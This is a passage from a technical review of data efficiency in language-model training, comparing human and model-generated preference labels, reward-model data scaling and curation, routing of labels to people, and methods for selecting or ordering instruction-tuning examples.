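A pair can be easy for a person to judge even when the model can't predict the answer. The two tax answers are worth comparing because two of the three ensemble members predict a clear preference, but in opposite directions. Comparing gibberish with a correct answer is just as easy for a person, but it wastes the label because the model can already predict the outcome. DRTS and DeltaUCB choose many pairs with predictable outcomes, which makes sense for building DPO training examples but much less when a person has to be paid for every label.

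None of the language-model experiments described here collected new labels from people. The judge that Melikidze and colleagues used matched human choices only 62.7 percent of the time on AlpacaEval 2. Its labels also lack the noise of human ones, so clear pairs might well have an even larger advantage in an experiment with people.

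## What do extra labels add, and which comparisons still need a human?

A developer who doesn't trust selection rules can buy more labels instead. How much those labels help depends on the kind of preference and on how carefully people judge. In one experiment, adding 12 million comparisons didn't improve the reward model, but comparisons from the same pool steadily improved it once people and language models had checked the labels.

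### More prompts or more responses?

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how much extra training data helps. It trained reward models to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems, using up to 11,000 problems and up to 40 solutions to each. A training set of 55,000 solutions can contain five solutions to every problem, or 40 solutions to an eighth of the problems. Among sets of equal size, those with more problems gave better reward models, judged by how well they picked one solution out of 4 or 64. With 40 solutions per problem, performance rose almost in a straight line with the number of problems. The experiments covered only mathematics, but the result fits Melo and colleagues' finding that varied prompts made a batch of labels more useful.

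Adding prompts helped much less when Hou and colleagues trained the policy. As they trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward model's scores kept rising, but results on mathematics and programming tests levelled off early. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests also fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. They suspect that errors in the reward model are the cause. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10 to 20 or 50 percent made the policy noticeably worse. The policy's prompts need no new human labels, because the reward model scores the responses, so these results don't show that more human labels stop improving a reward model.

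### Fifteen million votes

Nobody has paid for 15 million human comparisons, so *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used existing votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers paired answers to the same question and counted the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs.

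Before scaling up, the researchers compared sources using 800,000 pairs from each. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on StackExchange votes averaged 71.7 on five benchmarks, about nine points higher than with data from Quora (62.8) or Reddit (62.3).

The effect of volume differed between kinds of test:

| Kind of test | What the reward model must do | Effect of more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject a well-written answer that is off-topic or contains a planted error | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
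| Objective | Prefer the correct answer in mathematics, code or science | Loss fell steadily at 72 billion parameters, on some tests at 7 billion, and on none at 1.5 billion |
| Subjective | Predict the choices of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Loss soon levelled off or rose |

The last row doesn't establish a limit on how much a model can learn about taste from data, because the training labels came from StackExchange voters and the test labels from other people or from GPT-4. More votes from one community may not help predict the choices of another. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on other preference datasets instead, its accuracy on the Chatbot Arena choices was 63.3 percent with 7,000 pairs and 66.2 percent with 800,000. Those datasets differ in more than size, but the higher figure at least shows that the right labels can still improve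 accuracy.

Length explains part of the mismatch. StackExchange voters tend to prefer the longer answer, and the reward model learned this very early in training. By then it was already right on 82 percent of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, and that figure barely changed afterwards. On pairs in which the shorter answer had won, it started at 57 percent and improved slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Much of the extra data therefore taught the model to stop relying on length, which a judge that prefers long answers won't reward. When the 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 responses, AlpacaEval results peaked after 600,000 training pairs. Results on Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to look for concise answers, improved until about 10 million.

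Free votes can also replace some of the labels a developer would otherwise buy. Wang and colleagues continued training their 7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 human-annotated pairs, and used it to pick the best of 64 responses. Its picks scored 70.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 65.9 without the votes. They also beat the 67.9 scored by a model trained on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs without the votes. With 800,000 other pairs, the votes added only 2.2 points.

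Their largest run also shows why extrapolation is risky. The loss fell smoothly until about 12.6 million pairs, then dropped suddenly. A curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would not have predicted this drop, and the projection by Asghari and colleagues for offline training extends much further beyond its data.

### Curating 40 million public pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and trained their main models on a curated 26 million. Most of the comparisons already had labels, so the work was to determine which labels were reliable.

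The first stage covers about a million pairs and runs in eight rounds. People label a small "gold" set under strict rules, and language models label a larger "silver" set. In each round the researchers train a reward model on the silver set, test it on the gold set, and look for unlabelled or unverified pairs that resemble its mistakes. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. The number of similar pairs they fetch is

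k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8(1 − p) rounded up

Each pair that the reward model ranks wrongly adds eight other pairs. A pair that it ranks correctly adds four if p = 0.6 and one if p = 0.9.

Because this rule uses human labels to identify mistakes, it can also find mistakes that all members of an ensemble share, which a rule based on disagreement would miss. But it can't find a type of mistake unless the human-labelled gold set includes an example of it.

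Language models then label the fetched pairs. The prompts include similar human-labeled pairs from the gold set, and the final label combines repeated answers from several models.

The second stage processes the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labellers. A pair keeps its existing label if the best reward model so far agrees with it. Otherwise, the language models decide the label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provides another check, which about 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling. Both filters favour labels that already match the reward models' predictions, which can shift the preferences that later models learn.

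The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. It reached 77.3 percent on the Chatbot Arena choices, so scores could rise above the flat curves that Wang and colleagues reported.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the effects of volume and curation separately on an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs, and found that more data helped if the labels were good. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the score above that of the seed model, the reward model they had started from. Adding curated pairs kept raising the score, and the largest gain came in the second stage, which added the most data.

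In the same experiment, the reward model passed the previous best open model after training on 1.8 percent of the 16-million-pair mixture, or about 290,000 pairs. Those pairs were the first part of a training run on curated data and had not been chosen as the most informative. The result therefore shows how good the mixture was on average but provides little evidence about selection within it.

When Liu, Zeng and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs that had failed the checks and put them back, scores rose at every stage. In the final version, adding reversed pairs from the 14 million discards raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded comparisons were evidently worth learning from once their labels were corrected. Gao and colleagues had found no such benefit from reversing labels, but they chose pairs on which models had high losses. In the pairs that Liu, Zeng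 and colleagues reversed, a person or a language model had compared the two responses and preferred the one originally labeled as worse.

### What made human labels better

Two smaller tests measured the value of labelling. In the first, Liu, Zeng and colleagues drew a random set of unverified pairs and filtered it in different ways before adding it to the seed data. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. When the language models were given similar human-labelled examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than with their unaided labels, so the human labels also helped with pairs that no person had read.

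The second test varied what the human labellers had to work with:

| What labellers had | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full rules, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people labelled three sets of pairs with a similar mix of tasks. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so a difference between the sets could explain the 0.4-point gain from plain human labelling. The 3.2-point gain is much larger than 0.6 points.

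A person who only reads two answers may thus add little more than a language model does. The large gain came when people had to check facts with a search engine and run code before judging it. They could also consult other language models but remained responsible for the verdict. "Human labelling" covers both procedures, so a price per label is of little use unless you know which one it pays for. Checking answers this way must take much longer than only reading them, and the test used the same pairs for both procedures without equalizing their cost.

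These tests are good evidence that label quality matters, but much weaker evidence that the choice of pairs does. The sets were random or deliberately similar, and the checks decided which labels to keep. Neither test isolates the effect of selection, which would require comparing pairs that resemble the reward model's errors with random pairs labelled with the same care. The retrieval rule may well have helped, but the 2.3 and 3.2 points don't measure its effect.

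### Discarding pairs or weighting them

Disagreement between a reward model and a label is a natural thing to filter on, but it doesn't prove that the label is wrong, so the filter can throw away more than its designer intended. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, combined five public datasets for DPO. In four of them, an independent reward model agreed with the existing label on only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a code dataset, probably because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot.

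Their first mixture kept only well-written prompts and pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label. It had 170,000 pairs, 37 percent fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it averaged 54.2, against 54.0 with TuluDPO, but did worse on code and on following instructions. The filter had cut the share of information-seeking prompts from 48.6 to 28.5 percent and reasoning prompts from 19.0 to 5.8 percent. Putting back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs raised the average to 56.0. The final mixture is still 30 percent smaller than TuluDPO and gave better results on all eight models they trained. Some of this improvement may come from combining five datasets, since TuluDPO is only one of them.

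Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, keep every pair and learn how much each should count. The reward model trains on a weighted loss:

loss = w₁ × loss on pair 1 + w₂ × loss on pair 2 + …

All the weights start at 1. The method also needs a small set of trusted comparisons, called the target set, which represents what the developer cares about. It then works as follows:

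1. Train the reward model for a stretch, typically a tenth of the full run, with the current weights.
2. Measure its loss on the target set.
3. Calculate, for each training pair, how the target loss would have changed if that pair had counted slightly more. This means differentiating through all the training steps in the stretch.
4. Raise the weights of pairs that would have lowered the target loss and reduce the others, but never below zero.
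5. Continue with the next stretch, and repeat the whole run several times.

Earlier methods differentiated through a single training step, which takes less computation but misses effects that build up over many steps. Driss and colleagues found that differentiating through very short stretches of training made the results much worse.

Their main test used about 155,000 choices by Chatbot Arena users as training data. The target was comparisons in science, mathematics and code, labelled by qualified people or by checking the answer. Weighting cut the loss on unseen target comparisons by 15 percent, but from a poor baseline. In one set of runs, the loss without weighting was 0.663, only slightly better than the 0.693 of a model that gives every pair a 50 percent chance. Weighting lowered it to 0.557, which means the typical probability given to the preferred response (the geometric mean) rose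 from about 51.5 to 57.3 percent. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had learned very little about these subjects from the crowd votes, and weighting helped it learn more from the same votes.

Discarding pairs worked less well than weighting them. Three methods scored each pair and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. Their best result was a loss of 0.619, from keeping 90 percent of the pairs, against 0.578 for weighting in the same comparison. When the three methods kept only 10 percent, their losses ranged from 1.02 to 1.76, far worse than guessing. Length may be one reason. People preferred the shorter response in 40 percent of pairs in the full pool, but in 81 percent of the tenth kept by one method, TracIn. Length can't be the whole explanation, because another method, TRAK, kept a nearly normal share of 45 percent and still had a loss of 1.02. Training also repeated the remaining pairs to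 keep the number of steps equal, so at 10 percent the model saw each pair about ten times.

Weighting also made cheap AI-generated labels more useful. Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash relabel the Arena comparisons, and its labels matched the human ones 68 percent of the time. The team then combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini and tested on expert-level Arena prompts. The mixture did no better than the human labels alone with equal weights, but it did better than either source with learned weights.

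Like other curation, weighting doesn't directly reduce the label budget, but it suggests a good use for a few expensive labels. In tests with about 1,700 to 6,800 science and mathematics comparisons, reserving 250 as the target and training on the rest worked best each time. Those 250 labels taught the model more by guiding the weights than they would have as ordinary training pairs. The method needs a lot of computing for such a small model. With 77,000 pairs, it took about 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss that no method using less computing matched. But weights learned with the small model also improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters, and a simple formula based on each pair's text extended the weights to new data. Weighting can also overfit the target. With the expert prompts as the target, the first few adjustments improved results on unseen comparisons, but later ones made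 the results worse.

### Sending comparisons to people or to models

When a language model can label a comparison for a few cents, a person should label it only if that is likely to improve the label. Deciding this pair by pair is called routing. The quantity to estimate is

expected improvement = chance that the model's label is wrong − chance that the person's label is wrong

A human label improves on the model's label only if the person is less likely to be wrong. For two answers to a tax question, the model might be wrong 30 percent of the time and an accountant 5 percent, an improvement of 25 percentage points. A tired crowd worker might also be wrong 30 percent of the time, in which case only the accountant's label would be worth collecting. The model's uncertainty doesn't measure this improvement. The model may be uncertain about two equally good poems, but a human label wouldn't help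 because the person's choice would be arbitrary too.

Singhal and colleagues route prompts by how much versions of the reward model disagree. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose language model first labels everything using a short set of instructions. A reward model trains on those labels, and the distribution of its scores on its training data shows which labels are probably wrong. People correct those labels, the reward model trains again, and the cycle repeats. The stated aim is to match fully human labelling with much less human work.

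Sending people the labels that the reward model flags relies on the language model's mistakes being inconsistent. Suppose the language model labels 95 similar pairs correctly and 5 incorrectly. The reward model learns the pattern from the 95, so it gives a low score to the response the language model wrongly preferred in each of the other 5, and flags those labels. If the language model instead makes the same mistake on 95 of the 100, the reward model learns the mistake and flags the 5 correct labels. People will confirm those 5 and may never see the 95 wrong ones. The method therefore works best for isolated errors and worst for consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers.

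The most striking results for well-placed expert labels come from Google Research's work on detecting unsafe advertisements, summarised by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025) in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. Google replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, collected in five or six rounds on examples near the boundary between the categories. A 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts rose by 55 to 65 percent.

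That experiment used about 220 to 400 times fewer labels. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to the largest reduction in Google's production systems. More importantly, the experiment changed both who labelled the examples and how they were chosen. Experts also set the standard in the test, so a model trained on crowd labels is at a disadvantage wherever the crowd and the experts classify advertisements differently. Expert labels on randomly chosen advertisements would separate the two effects. Without that comparison, the reduction in labels could come mostly from using experts, which the tests by Liu, Zeng and colleagues make quite plausible. The task is also simpler than comparing responses, because each advertisement gets its own label under a written policy.

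People are most needed to compare language-model responses when checking them takes knowledge or effort that the labelling model doesn't apply. In code and mathematics, running a program or comparing a final answer with the known one can often replace human judgment. No tool can settle matters of taste, so those labels need to come from the people whose preferences the model is supposed to follow. The flat curves in the StackExchange experiment show that even millions of votes from other people may help little.

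### One budget, four plans

These choices draw on the same budget. Suppose, with invented prices and error rates, that a developer has $10,000 to spend on labels. A quick human label costs $1 and is wrong 25 percent of the time. A careful label, with guidelines and tools, costs $4 and is wrong 5 percent of the time. A language model's label costs 4 cents and is wrong 20 percent of the time.

If a labeller records the wrong answer at random with probability e, a label on an evenly matched pair keeps only part of its Fisher information:

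share kept = (1 − 2e)²

When the two items in a pair are equally good, a quick label carries 0.25 times as much information as an error-free label, and a careful label carries 0.81 times as much. These shares are lower when one item is better than the other. Multiplying the share by the number of labels gives a rough estimate of how many error-free labels would provide the same information.

| Plan | Labels | Wrong labels | Value in error-free labels |
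|---|---|---|---|
| More labels: quick, random pairs | 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 |
| Better labels: careful, random pairs | 2,500 | 5% | 2,025 |
| Better-chosen labels: quick, selected pairs | 9,000 | 25% | 3,375 |
| Routing: language model first, people check 2,400 pairs | 10,000 | 9.2% | 6,700 |

The third plan spends $1,000 on computing and assumes that selection saves a third of the labels, as it did for Melo and colleagues on Reddit posts, so each selected label is worth 1.5 random ones. If selection saves nothing, as in the tests by Gleave and Irving, the plan yields the equivalent of 2,250 random labels, fewer than the same budget would buy without selection. Selection has to save more than 10 percent of the labels to recover the computing cost.

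Careful labels do worse than quick ones here only because they cost more. They would do better than quick random labels at any price below $3.24, and at $2 they would be worth 4,050, more than the selected quick labels. Asking three people for quick labels on the same pair is a poor substitute. Their majority vote is wrong about 16 percent of the time and keeps 0.47 of the information, while three quick labels on different pairs keep 0.75 in total.

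In the last plan, the language model labels 10,000 pairs for $400 and gets 2,000 wrong. People then carefully check the 2,400 most doubtful labels, half of which are wrong, and 920 errors remain. If people checked 2,400 labels at random instead, 1,640 errors would remain and the value would be about 4,500. In this example, choosing which labels people check adds more value than choosing which pairs to label in the first place.

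But the same arithmetic probably overvalues the language model's labels, because it assumes that errors are random and cancel out as labels accumulate, whereas a language model tends to repeat its mistakes. By this formula, spending the whole $10,000 on the language model would buy 250,000 labels, equivalent to 90,000 error-free ones, and no plan involving people could match that. The 12 million uncurated pairs that added nothing are a reason to doubt this result.

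Suppose all 2,000 errors fall on 3,000 pairs that compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one. Two thirds of the labels on these pairs are wrong, so the reward model learns to prefer the long wrong answer, and 250,000 labels with the same fault only make it more confident. If people carefully relabel 2,400 of the 3,000, about 520 wrong labels remain, or 17 percent, and the reward model learns to prefer the short correct answer. A routing rule based on the reward model's uncertainty might never send these pairs to people. A random check of 300 of the 10,000 pairs would include about 90 of them, about 60 with wrong labels, enough for someone to notice the pattern.

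## Does a small, well-chosen set of instructions beat a large one?

A small, well-chosen set can beat a large one, but less often than early studies suggested. In one large test, 326,000 examples chosen for particular tasks did as well as the whole pool of 5.8 million. But many of the selection rules that first made a few thousand examples look sufficient did no better than random selection when other researchers tested them on bigger pools.

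### What selection saves

Instruction data pairs a prompt with an example answer, and training makes the model more likely to write that answer. Leaving an example out saves training time and, more importantly, stops the model from imitating the answer if it is bad. It doesn't save a label, as leaving out a comparison would, because the answer already exists.

Training takes fairly little computing time. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), training on 10,000 examples took about half an hour on one H100 graphics card. Training on 2.5 million took 62 hours on eight cards, or about 500 GPU-hours. A selection rule that uses more computing than it saves is worthwhile only if it produces a better model.

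### From LIMA to LESS

Interest in small sets grew after LIMA, a 2023 project in which people carefully chose 1,000 examples. According to Ivison and colleagues, users preferred the model trained on them to models trained on noisier datasets ten times as large. Because the models were trained on different datasets, this doesn't show that a chosen sample beats a random one from the same pool.

Later methods automated the choice. AlpaGasus (2023) has GPT-3.5 grade each of the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset from 1 to 5 and keeps the best, about 9,000. DEITA (2023) scores examples for complexity and quality, then adds them one at a time, skipping any that are too similar to those already chosen. LESS (2024) picks examples that would update the model in nearly the same direction as a few solved examples of a target task would.

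### Random selection in large pools

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six selection rules on two pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. The researchers used each rule to choose 10,000 examples and also drew five random samples of that size. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

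| Pool and model | Five random samples | Six selection rules | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 57.0 to 59.3 | 54.0 to 59.6 | 59.7 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 51.6 to 54.0 | 47.6 to 53.5 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.5 to 59.6 | 53.8 to 60.5 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 52.8 to 54.4 | 51.2 to 54.6 | 54.6 |

Of the 24 results for selection rules, five are higher than the best of the five random samples and ten are lower than the worst. A rule equivalent to random selection would beat all five samples about one time in six, or four times in 24. The whole pool also did at least as well as nearly every chosen set.

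Xia and colleagues also report a significance test in which no rule beat random selection, but this is weak evidence because the test ranks scores from different benchmarks together. Those scores run from about 30 to over 80, so a gain of two or three points would be hard to detect. Their test of LESS is also unfair, because LESS needs a target task and its target here was 1,000 random examples from the pool.

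*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) covered more than 60 set-ups, selecting up to 10,000 examples from pools of 15,000 to 196,000. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its lead shrank as the budget grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Another rule did best on the Dolly dataset with 5,000 examples but worst with 10,000, so a developer who ran a small trial first would have picked the wrong method.

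The rules were still useful. When Diddee and Ippolito sampled randomly from only the examples that no rule had chosen, the resulting models were usually worse than all the others. Avoiding those examples may therefore matter more than finding the best ones.

### Selecting by similarity to a task

Ivison and colleagues went further in scale, with a pool of 5.8 million examples gathered for Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model. The method that did best, RDS+ (representation-based data similarity), starts from a few examples of each task the model should do well, called queries. It then works as follows:

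1. Run every query and every candidate through a language model, and take the list of numbers that its last layer produces at each token.
2. Average these lists into one per example, giving later tokens more weight. In a three-token text the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens count more because the model reads from left to right, so only the later lists reflect the whole text.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each query and each candidate. It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
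4. Let the queries take turns. Each takes the most similar candidate still available, until the budget runs out.

With several tasks, a candidate's score for each task is its highest similarity to any of that task's queries, and the method selects examples for each task in turn. Averaging the scores across tasks worked less well (47.9 against 50.9). Similarities to the mathematics queries were higher overall than those to the chat queries, so mathematics examples would have crowded out the rest.

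The next table compares RDS+ with the other rules on seven tests. In the first two columns, each rule that could use queries selected a separate set of 10,000 for each test. In the last column, each rule selected one set for all seven tests.

| Rule | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
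| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| Similarity, NV-Embed model | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Similarity, GTR model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD divides the model's loss on the answer given the prompt by its loss on the answer alone, and keeps the examples where the prompt helps least. LESS needed too much compute to run on the large pool. In the last column, only RDS+ and one other similarity method did better than balanced random selection, which draws equally from each source and takes no extra compute. Balancing alone added 3 points, because one source, Open Orca, makes up about 70 percent of the pool.

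RDS+ matched training on everything when it selected 326,000 examples, and outperformed it with more than a million. It also beat the mixture people put together for Tülu 2, which scored 49.5. On a later pool of 4.8 million examples built for Tülu 3, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model, its lead over random selection was smaller, at 76.1 against 74.7.

The queries RDS+ uses come from the same benchmarks as the tests, which gives it an advantage over random selection that a developer won't always have. When Ivison and colleagues took queries from Arena-Hard instead, the score was still 50.4 on the Tülu 2 pool, but on the Tülu 3 pool it fell to 67.3, far below random selection. The model got better at the kind of request in the queries and worse at other things. Its AlpacaEval score rose to 84.5, while its accuracy on TyDiQA, which asks questions in many languages, dropped from about 70 to 49.4.

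### Counting the computing

RDS+ has to read the whole pool before it can choose anything. For a model with N parameters, reading a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N. Ivison and colleagues train for two passes and charge RDS+ for two readings of each candidate, so

cost of scoring P candidates = cost of training on P/3 examples

Scoring 5.8 million candidates therefore takes as much computing as training on 1.9 million examples, so a fair comparison for 326,000 chosen examples is a random sample of about 2.3 million. With computing held equal, RDS+ did no better than random selection when it chose fewer examples, but from roughly 326,000 upwards it did better, by about two points on average. In practice, RDS+ may overtake random selection at a smaller size, because the method as described needs to read each candidate only once.

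Smaller models can also do the scoring. Eight models trained on the selected data averaged 61.9 when a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did the scoring and 63.0 when a 7-billion-parameter Llama did.

On small datasets, choosing can cost more than training on everything. Diddee and Ippolito estimated both in dollars:

| Dataset | AlpaGasus | IFD | DEITA | Training on all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
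| Dolly, 15,000 | 4 | 32 | 10 | 5 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 | 13 | 111 | 34 | 16 |
| FLAN subset, 88,000 | 21 | 188 | 57 | 29 |
| Evol-Instruct, 196,000 | 50 | 427 | 130 | 216 |

This computing time barely depends on how many examples the developer keeps, because a rule has to score every candidate. Some methods are much slower. Xia and colleagues gave up on one that would have needed over 2,000 hours on 40 graphics cards. A developer can save computing time by reusing the scores for later models, unless the scores depend on the model.

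### Why the early gains didn't carry over

The early methods started with pools that were easy to improve. Alpaca came from a single source, and removing its weak answers left a better dataset. Cleaner pools have fewer weak answers to remove. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) found that its method worked best when it kept 50 percent of Orca-GPT4 and 80 percent of Evol-Instruct, datasets it describes as richer than Alpaca.

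Errors in the score also matter more when the pool is larger. Keeping 9,000 of 52,000 examples takes roughly the top sixth, while keeping 10,000 of 5.8 million takes the top 0.2 percent, where many examples probably rank so high because of errors in the score. This would explain why IFD and the highest-loss rule did worse with the larger pool, even though it contained all the examples in the smaller one.

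One such quirk is length. Xia and colleagues found that the instructions chosen with IFD from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens, whereas choosing by highest loss favoured long answers. They then grouped the examples by topic and selected by length within each group. Llama 3 8B trained on these selections scored 56.2 with OpenHermes and 55.5 with WildChat, higher than with any random sample or any of the six rules. Qwen2-7B gained nothing, so long examples may mainly help weaker base models.

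Relying on a single benchmark can hide these problems. In the 326,000-example test, IFD had one of the highest AlpacaEval scores, 57.4 compared with 43.2 for balanced random selection. But on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage, IFD scored 17.0 and random selection scored 87.9. Diddee and Ippolito found almost no correlation between results on AlpacaEval and on IFEval, even though both are meant to measure how well a model follows instructions.

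### Covering the pool

Random samples do well partly because they resemble the pool. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five measures of difficulty on three multiple-choice datasets and found that random selection often did as well or better. They sorted the examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the chosen set with its share of the pool. Random samples always matched the pool most closely, and accuracy fell as the match worsened, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Those correlations appear to combine sets of different sizes. Larger sets match the pool better and also train better models, so size may explain part of the correlation.

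Their own rule divides the data into as many clusters as there are examples to choose and takes one example from each. It did about as well as random selection on the single-subject datasets, and occasionally better. On the much more varied Tülu 3 mixture, it beat all the other methods when the budget was small. Similarly, Melo and colleagues found that choosing varied prompts helped with comparisons.

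Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) combine coverage with quality in *H-MSAE*. They train a small network to break each example into concepts, and give less credit each time a concept comes up again. If the credit grew with the square root of the count, for instance, the first example of a concept would add 1 and the second 0.41. They weight the credit by quality scores and use quotas to keep short examples from filling the selected set.

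Their test is the most direct recent comparison of small and large instruction sets. They chose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tülu 3 training mixture and trained three sizes of Qwen3. Half of the average score comes from tests with objective answers and half from chat tests that a model judges.

| Model | Random 50,000 | H-MSAE 50,000 | All 939,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 43.3 | 46.3 | 44.7 |
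| 4 billion | 55.5 | 58.2 | 57.2 |
| 8 billion | 57.3 | 61.6 | 56.5 |

On the objective tests, models trained on the chosen 50,000 instructions and models trained on the full set score within less than a point of each other at every model size. On chat, the small set gives higher scores, by about 3 points for the two smaller models and 10 for the largest. So 5 percent of this data seems to be enough for skills with right answers, and adding the other 95 percent seems to make chat answers worse, at least by the judge's scores.

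The seven older rules in the test beat random selection in 17 of 21 cases, a much better record than in 2024. Some of the improvement comes from the heavy weight on chat. IFD, for example, beat random selection on the two smaller models almost entirely because of the chat tests. The random baseline is also a single run at each model size, and the 8-billion-parameter run looks like a bad one, because it scored 66.7 on MMLU, a test of exam questions, while all the other 50,000-example sets gave about 78.

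H-MSAE took about seven hours on one graphics card to choose the 50,000 examples, while MIG, the strongest older rule, took nearly 37. Most of H-MSAE's time went on scoring the examples' quality and turning them into lists of numbers. Results improved as the set grew to 50,000 examples, but hardly at all beyond that.

### When the target is known

Knowing the task in advance can make selection far more useful for some tasks. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on subsets of several pools. Selecting examples with LESS instead of at random raised TyDiQA scores from 51.4 to 62.6 on one pool and from 50.6 to 61.1 on another, but raised MMLU scores by only 0.9 and 0.2 points. This is probably because few examples in a mostly English pool help with TyDiQA's non-English questions, so a random sample misses most of them, while MMLU draws on knowledge the model already has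 from pretraining.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, separated how methods represent examples from how they pick them. LESS represents a candidate by the update it would cause, and scores it against a query as

influence = sum over checkpoints of learning rate × cos(query gradient, candidate update)

The checkpoints are snapshots from a short trial run. To test the score, the researchers sorted about 198,000 examples into ten groups by their distance from the queries and trained a separate copy of Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. Loss on the queries rose steadily with distance when distance was measured with LESS, but not with RDS+ or another similarity method based on a small text encoder, so LESS is the better guide to loss. But lower loss didn't always mean better results. On four of five tasks, training on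 the text encoder's nearest group gave a better model than training on LESS's nearest group.

The ranking of methods also changed with the pool of examples. With examples from Tülu 2, LESS did best on three of the five tasks. With Dolci Instruct, a newer collection, RDS+ and the text encoder often matched or beat LESS in reasoning, code and mathematics. With both pools, random selection became more competitive as the number of selected examples grew from 500 to 10,000.

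Nayak and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this convergence. It limits the advantage over random selection by a sum whose main shrinking term is proportional to

B^(−1/d)

where B is the budget and d the number of dimensions. LESS uses 8,192 dimensions, and with that value the term falls by only 0.04 percent between 500 and 10,000 examples. The theorem can explain the convergence only if the data really vary along far fewer dimensions, which the researchers think possible. A simpler explanation is that the pool runs out of examples close to the task, so a larger budget has to include less relevant ones.

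A developer can also use the model's own mistakes to choose instruction data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMD chose instruction data aimed at the weaknesses of its open model, Instella-MoE.

### Fewer examples or better ones?

A small set may beat the whole pool because it is smaller, rather than because its examples were well chosen. *InstructDiff* (2026) selected 10,000 of 100,000 mathematics examples and scored 29.8, compared with 27.2 for the full set. A random 10,000 scored 27.9, so about 1.9 points of the gain came from choosing the examples and the rest from using fewer. Superfilter, an older filter, scored 27.5, slightly worse than random. In the first TyDiQA test above, the full pool scored 47.5, four points below a random subset of it.

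In Diddee and Ippolito's experiments, both chosen and random subsets often beat the full dataset too. They note that this may be partly because they didn't tune the training settings for the full dataset. If so, better settings would reduce the advantage of small sets over large ones, but not necessarily that of chosen sets over random ones.

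## Does the order of training examples matter?

A curriculum is an order in which a model sees its training examples, usually from easy to hard. Unlike selection, it keeps every example. Reordering 60,000 labelled comparisons doesn't reduce the cost of labelling them, so the only possible benefit is a better model from the same labels. In most tests that change only the order, results move by a point or two, and not always in the expected direction. Larger gains tend to come from methods that also drop difficult pairs, update the reference model or train for longer.

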